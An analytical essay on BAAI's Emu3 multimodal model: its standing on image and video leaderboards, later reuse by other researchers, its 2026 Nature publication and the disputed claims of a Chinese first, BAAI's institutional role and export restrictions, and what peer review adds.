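On 29 November 2026, OpenAI's models held the top three places in the art category of Arena (2026), where GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst scored 1,422 points. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 came fourth with 1,376. Three open models ranked much lower in the list of 88, with HunyuanImage 3.0 in 42nd place, the original Qwen-Image in 71st and Bagel in last.

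Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks 165 models, the newest of them from September 2026. These are some whose design is at least partly known:

| Model | Rank | Elo | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | 1 | 1195 | probably autoregressive, inferred from GPT-4o |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 4 | 1153 | probably autoregressive, inferred from Aurora |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct | 47 | 994 | text and diffusion in one transformer |
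| Qwen-Image | 105 | 888 | language model followed by a diffusion model |
| FLUX.1-dev | 129 | 841 | diffusion |
| SDXL | 161 | 677 | diffusion |
| Janus-Pro | 164 | 532 | discrete tokens, one at a time |

If the inferences about OpenAI and xAI are right, autoregressive models are among the highest ranked, while the best-known open model with discrete tokens is second from last. The method can't account for such a wide spread, so money, data and the strength of the language model must matter more.

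Janus-Pro's ranking also shows that automatic benchmarks can disagree with people's preferences. It beat SDXL on WISE with rewritten prompts, but SDXL leads it by 145 points in blind votes, which implies that people would prefer SDXL's picture about 70% of the time. The low resolution of Janus-Pro's pictures is probably part of the reason.

#### Where Emu3.5 would stand

No Emu model appears in the ranking by Artificial Analysis. Arena lists 31 models without price data, which is where a model with no commercial service would normally appear. Emu3.5, the newest open Emu model, isn't among them, so it has no rank in either list.

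The model's absence from the Artificial Analysis ranking isn't evidence that people dislike its pictures. The released version may take minutes per picture, which makes it awkward to include in a test with thousands of votes. The lack of a commercial service can't fully explain the absence, because Artificial Analysis ranks Qwen-Image-2.1 and one version of HunyuanImage 3.0, which have no commercial service either.

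In BAAI's own tests in late 2025, Emu3.5 scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and about as well as Qwen-Image. Those two models now rank 54th and 105th. As a rough guess, Emu3.5 would rank near the middle of the table, more than 200 points behind the leaders, if voters agreed with the benchmarks, though Janus-Pro's result shows that they might easily disagree.

### Video rankings

Three models share the lead in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, whose newest entries date from August 2026. They are ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 (1,191), MiniMax H3 (1,184) and Google's Gemini Omni Flash (1,182), with margins of error of 7 to 9 points. Grok Imagine's video model is fourth with 1,111. For clips without sound, it is only 37 points behind the leader, so it should win about 45% of direct comparisons with that model.

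Seedance would be a diffusion model under Activant Capital's classification. MiniMax H3 has open weights, and gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) also reports an open model in the top three in November.

The text-to-video list is older, with entries up to May 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, Seedance 2.0 tied with HappyHorse-1.0, a model from an Alibaba group, at 1,211 points, more than 100 ahead of any other model. By mid-November, Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 were only sixth and seventh in Arena's separate video ranking, followed by Alibaba's Wan 3.0, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

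Neither of the Artificial Analysis video lists includes an Emu model.

### Who has reused Emu3

Some press accounts of the *Nature* paper credit Emu3 with wide influence on industry. The clearest test is whether other people have used its weights, code or tokenizer.

The most substantial example from outside BAAI and groups close to it is Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre. Xu and colleagues say they modelled their approach on Chameleon and Emu3, and they use Emu3.5's tokenizer, which they chose over Emu3's for its efficiency. They convert every training image into tokens once, before training, and train on those tokens with almost unmodified language-model software.

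Their measurements support BAAI's argument that using a single method simplifies computing infrastructure. Text-only test runs processed 5,300 to 5,500 tokens per second per GPU, and the first stage with images and audio processed 5,474. Adding the two media hardly slowed processing, because no image encoder had to run during training.

However, Apertus cannot generate images. It predicts image tokens only in the first stage of its multimodal training. After that, it is trained to predict only text, and the released models can output only text. The Swiss team therefore adopted only the half of BAAI's design that DeepSeek had rejected, the use of discrete tokens to understand images.

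Robotics researchers built UniVLA and UD-VLA on Emu3's weights, though some of the UniVLA team worked at BAAI. Researchers have also built on other open models. The robot model WorldVLA started from Chameleon, according to *LIBERO-Plus*, and *WorldBagel* (2026) builds on Bagel.

Emu3 has also become a standard test case. Teng and colleagues used it to measure faster decoding. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) uses Emu3's tokenizer to illustrate a problem with hidden watermarks in generated images. A detector has to convert the image back into tokens, and some of these differ from the ones the model produced, which damages the watermark. *End-to-End Vision Tokenizer Tuning* (2025) criticises Emu3 for passing on only each token's number and discarding its codebook vector, and proposes training the tokenizer and the language model together.

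These are research projects and publicly funded models, not commercial products. Meituan's LongCat-Next and Kuaishou's Kelix show that companies are interested in discrete image tokens, but Chameleon had published that idea before Emu3, so the resemblance to Emu3 doesn't establish where the companies got it. Developers of closed models may have learned from Emu3 without saying so. The documented cases show that Emu3 influenced research, but the claim about industry goes beyond the available evidence.

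## Publication in Nature and the claims of a Chinese first

*Nature* published the Emu3 paper online on 28 January 2026, 16 months after the preprint. Chinese news reports called this a national first but disagreed about what kind of first it was. One version of the claim is plainly false, and whether the others are true depends on what counts as a "large model" and a "research institution".

### The published paper

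*破纪录!华人学者一天发表了22篇Nature论文* (王, 2026) lists the Emu3 paper among 43 research papers that *Nature* put online on the same day. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, and Wang Zhongyuan, its director, are the corresponding authors, and Xinlong Wang is one of several joint first authors. Geopolitechs dates the paper to February, perhaps because it appeared in a print issue that month or because Chinese newspapers were still covering it then.

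The preprint was titled "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", but the paper appeared in *Nature* as "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models". The new title describes a method without claiming that other methods are unnecessary. Journals tend to prefer plain titles, so the change doesn't show that reviewers objected to the stronger claim.

*Nature*'s editors commented that the result matters for building scalable, unified multimodal systems, according to 晋 in *Guangming Daily*. In the reported comment, the editors praise a direction of research but don't claim that Emu3 beats specialised models or that diffusion has become unnecessary.

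Some coverage confuses Emu3 with Emu3.5. 雷峰网's report on BAAI's June 2026 conference credits the *Nature* paper to Emu3.5 in one passage and to Emu3 in another. Huang says in the Geopolitechs interview that BAAI completed the published work in 2024 with the first version of Emu3. The journal's review therefore did not cover Emu3.5's much better image scores.

### What was Emu3 the first of?

The most common claim is that Emu3 was the first large-model result led by a Chinese research institution to appear in *Nature*. 晋 and 雷峰网 both make this claim, as does 梁 in *国产AI大模型密集上新 22股获融资客大手笔买入*, an article about AI shares that cites *Science and Technology Daily*. 董 calls the paper the second on a Chinese large model in *Nature*, after DeepSeek's, and the first that a Chinese research institution completed independently. Geopolitechs makes the strongest claim, that no research institute in China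 had published in the journal's main edition before.

That last claim is wrong. The publications page of the Institute of Biophysics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists a *Nature* paper on allergic airway inflammation from 30 July 2025. 王 also records papers from several of the academy's institutes on the day Emu3 appeared, including one on a group of Cambrian fossils. The writer probably dropped "large-model" from the usual claim.

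#### DeepSeek-R1 and Pangu-Weather

DeepSeek published its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. R1 works with text and specialises in reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming. CGTN's *DeepSeek's R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM* (2025) calls DeepSeek a start-up, so R1 doesn't contradict a claim about research institutions. (The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, since DeepSeek's registered Chinese name includes the word "research".)

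Huawei had published Pangu-Weather in *Nature* two years earlier, in 2023. It is a transformer trained on decades of weather records to forecast temperature, wind and other conditions around the world. It has far fewer parameters than Emu3 and can't hold a conversation or generate pictures. If it counts as a large model, Emu3 was at best the third from China in *Nature*, not the second.

Chinese usage often includes such systems. 孙 and 华 (2025), reporters at *Science and Technology Daily*, quote an aerodynamics researcher who defines a large model, in the broad sense, as a deep-learning model with many parameters and a complex structure. Their examples include a model that reconstructs fossils. BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, tells them that "scientific large models" might revolutionise research methods. BAAI could not easily adopt this usage in general but exclude Pangu-Weather when counting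 papers in *Nature*.

Pangu-Weather does not refute the claim about research institutions, because Huawei is a company. NowcastNet, which forecasts heavy rain a few hours ahead, is a harder case. Researchers at Tsinghua University and China's weather service published it in *Nature* in 2023. It would refute the claim only if a university counts as a research institution and a specialised rain forecaster counts as a large model. The second condition is plausible, since a 2024 newsletter from the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology uses the term "large model" for a weather-forecasting system from Tsinghua.

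| Claim about Emu3 | "Large model" means a general-purpose model | "Large model" includes scientific models |
|---|---|---|
| Second Chinese large-model team in *Nature*, after DeepSeek | probably true | false, because of Pangu-Weather |
| First large-model result led by a Chinese research institution | probably true | doubtful if universities count, because of NowcastNet |
| First Chinese paper on a multimodal large model | probably true | probably true |
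| First *Nature* paper from a Chinese research institute | false | false |

The claim about multimodal models is the safest, since R1 handles text and the two forecasting models handle weather data. It also best reflects what is distinctive about Emu3.

The word "independently" in 董's version is harder to defend than "led by". Peking University's *PKU Publishes 6 Papers in Top Journals within 48 Hours* (2026) includes Emu3 among the university's own papers and credits it to Huang and his team at its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Huang is both a professor there and BAAI's chairman, so both institutions can reasonably claim some of the credit.

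### What kind of institution BAAI is

BAAI is a non-profit laboratory in Wudaokou, the university district of north-west Beijing. The computer scientist Zhang Hongjiang founded it in November 2018, with AI companies, universities and research institutes as founding members. It had about 100 employees in 2023, so the Emu3 team of about 50 was a very large commitment, even if some members came from outside.

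The city of Beijing is an important backer of BAAI. According to 董, Huang said at the 2026 conference that the city had given BAAI a flexible structure and ten years of stable support. If that period began when BAAI was founded, it ends in 2028.

BAAI became known for WuDao, a series of large models from 2021. WuDao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, although parameter count is a poor measure of quality. WuDao could already write text about images and generate images from descriptions.

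In 2020, BAAI brought together more than a hundred people to work on large models. They included Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin and Liu Zhiyuan, who later founded or co-founded the AI companies Zhipu, Moonshot AI and ModelBest. Zhipu has since listed on the stock market, according to 界面新闻. Wang describes this as the intended division of labour. He says BAAI finished exploring language models two years ago, handed them over to companies, and no longer does research on pure language models.

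雷峰网 reports that by June 2026 BAAI had released more than 200 open models, with over a billion downloads in total. Emu3 is one of them, as is BGE, a family of models that turn text into vectors for search. Download counts include automated and repeated downloads, so they don't show how many people use the models.

#### The US Entity List

The US government restricts exports to BAAI. The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security added the institute to its Entity List with effect from 25 March 2025, between the preprint and the *Nature* paper (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). The bureau said that BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation. It also said that the two had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but the rule names no particular model and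 gives no evidence.

Anyone sending BAAI an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. The rule also covers some products made outside the United States with American technology. This makes it harder for BAAI to obtain advanced chips, the main equipment for training a successor to Emu3. BAAI leads the development of FlagOS, software that lets AI models run on chips from many manufacturers. 雷峰网 reports that it supports 32 chips from 18 companies. This is especially useful to developers that can't count on buying American hardware.

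### Why an institute made this bet

Huang argues in the Geopolitechs interview that neither a university nor a company was well placed to build Emu3. A professor can explore a theoretical question alone, but a complete system needs a team, money and time, and the field may move on during a year spent raising the money. Companies have the money, but Huang says they are generally unwilling to spend heavily on a technical path that is still "more of a belief than a proven solution" and would rather turn something others have tested into a product.

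BAAI, in this account, sits between the two. It has stable funding and standing teams, so its researchers could build the model as soon as they agreed on the autoregressive approach. Companies would invest much larger sums once the approach had been shown to work. Wang also told 界面新闻 that a research institute should be willing to risk failure.

BAAI can decide quickly. 董 describes a boxed lunch in early 2026 where Wang met two young researchers. One of them, Chen Boyuan of the Physis project, drew a model architecture on a whiteboard, and they decided almost immediately to pursue it together. A university grant committee would have taken longer, and a long review can block an unusual idea but can also find its flaws.

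Huang's account only partly fits the history of token-based models. OpenAI's first DALL-E generated images one token at a time in 2021, and Meta published CM3Leon in 2023 and Chameleon in May 2024, so companies had spent heavily on this approach before Emu3. BAAI differed in persisting with it, including video, and aiming for strong results in both generation and interpretation. OpenAI had switched to diffusion for DALL-E 2, the sort of pragmatism Huang describes.

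Universities can also do this kind of work, as the Swiss Apertus models show. But the Swiss team had public computing power on a scale that few professors have access to, and they started after Chameleon and Emu3 had shown that the approach could work.

WuDao is the best example of companies taking over what BAAI had started. It was less risky than Emu3 because OpenAI had already shown with GPT-3 what a large language model could do. Companies have been slower to adopt Emu3's full design.

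Distance from the market also has a drawback. A company that sold the original Emu3 would have learned within days that customers don't want to wait six minutes for a picture. Huang could reply that the company would then have dropped the design before discovering, as BAAI did, how to speed it up. Both points seem right to me. Stable funding lets an institute continue an experiment that looks unpromising, whether or not it really is.

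### What peer review adds to a public model

Much of the early praise for Emu3 rested on BAAI's own description. In issue 386 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) quotes BAAI's researchers as saying that focusing on tokens "unlocks significant potential for scaling both during training and inference". People attribute this frequently quoted line to Clark himself.

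Clark himself found Emu3's output compelling. He wrote that there "isn't any particular magic to Emu3" and considered the model notable for its simplicity. He expected developers to add other kinds of data, such as audio, radar and 3D, to such models over time. He reported no tests of the model in the newsletter, which appeared on 7 October 2024, ten days after the date of the preprint.

Reviewers for a journal can ask for things that a newsletter writer can't. After reviewers commented on the DeepSeek-R1 paper, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. The supplementary material also gave the training cost for the first time, about $294,000, as Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek’s R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM* reports. That figure leaves out the far more expensive base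 model on which DeepSeek built R1. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, said that unless developers share much of this process publicly, it is very hard to evaluate whether their systems pose risks.

The day after R1 appeared, *Nature* asked for more such papers in an editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025). According to its subtitle, peer review is good for AI models.

The Emu3 preprint leaves out the number of training tokens and the computing power used, so reviewers had good reason to ask for them. The press accounts of the published paper don't give these figures either.

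The clearest addition in the Nature version is the CALVIN test that Huang describes, since the preprint has no robot experiments. It is not known whether BAAI added the test on its own initiative or because reviewers asked for more.

Peer reviewers normally judge whether a paper's methods are sound and its conclusions follow from the results, but they very rarely have the means to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model. Review also can't keep a paper's comparisons current. By January 2026, BAAI had already replaced Emu3 with Emu3.5, and many of the models it was originally compared with were out of date.

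Publication does not end the argument about a paper, either. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher explains why they wrote a critical review of the R1 study's methodological rigour, ethical governance and scientific claims.

Outside groups had tested Emu3's image abilities well before the paper came out, and a prospective user can learn more about the model's pictures from their results than from the paper's acceptance by a journal. Those groups could not test video generation, so peer review may have been more valuable there, provided the reviewers asked to see more than selected clips.

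Wang told Dong that publication means the academic world endorses BAAI's technical approach. This overstates what publication means, since reviewers can accept a paper without agreeing that other developers should give up diffusion.

### An engineering result in a science journal

The Geopolitechs interviewer asked Huang why BAAI had sent an engineering result to a journal that usually favours fundamental science. Huang said he hoped to "correct the biases of traditional natural science". Natural scientists look for the laws behind things that already exist, such as living cells, but an AI system has to be built before anyone can study it. Huang said that if researchers had to wait for a complete theory, they might not build AI in 300 years.

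He cites the Wright brothers, who flew before aerodynamics was a mature science. He also objects to a remark he attributes to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that DeepSeek's model might be China's best but showed no new scientific progress. Huang thinks this applies the standards of a discovery to an invention. In his view, understanding the principles is desirable but shouldn't be a condition for building or publishing something that works.

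I think Huang is right that a working system can be an important result before anyone can explain it. But the Wright brothers' example supports careful experiments more than it supports doing without theory. They built a wind tunnel in 1901 and compared many small model wings under the same conditions, because the published figures for lift had misled them. The equivalent for Emu3 would be a matched comparison with diffusion, which the preprint lacks.

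Huang also says that any finite set of tests gives only a small window on intelligence. That may be true, but test scores and human ratings are most of the evidence BAAI has offered for Emu3. It is hard to rely on them to show that the model works while playing them down as a standard.

Huang told 晋 that the result confirms that the generative approach applies universally, and, as in his case against diffusion, he treats the autoregressive method as the only universal one. A working model isn't enough to support these broader conclusions, because it shows that the autoregressive method can work but doesn't rule out other methods.
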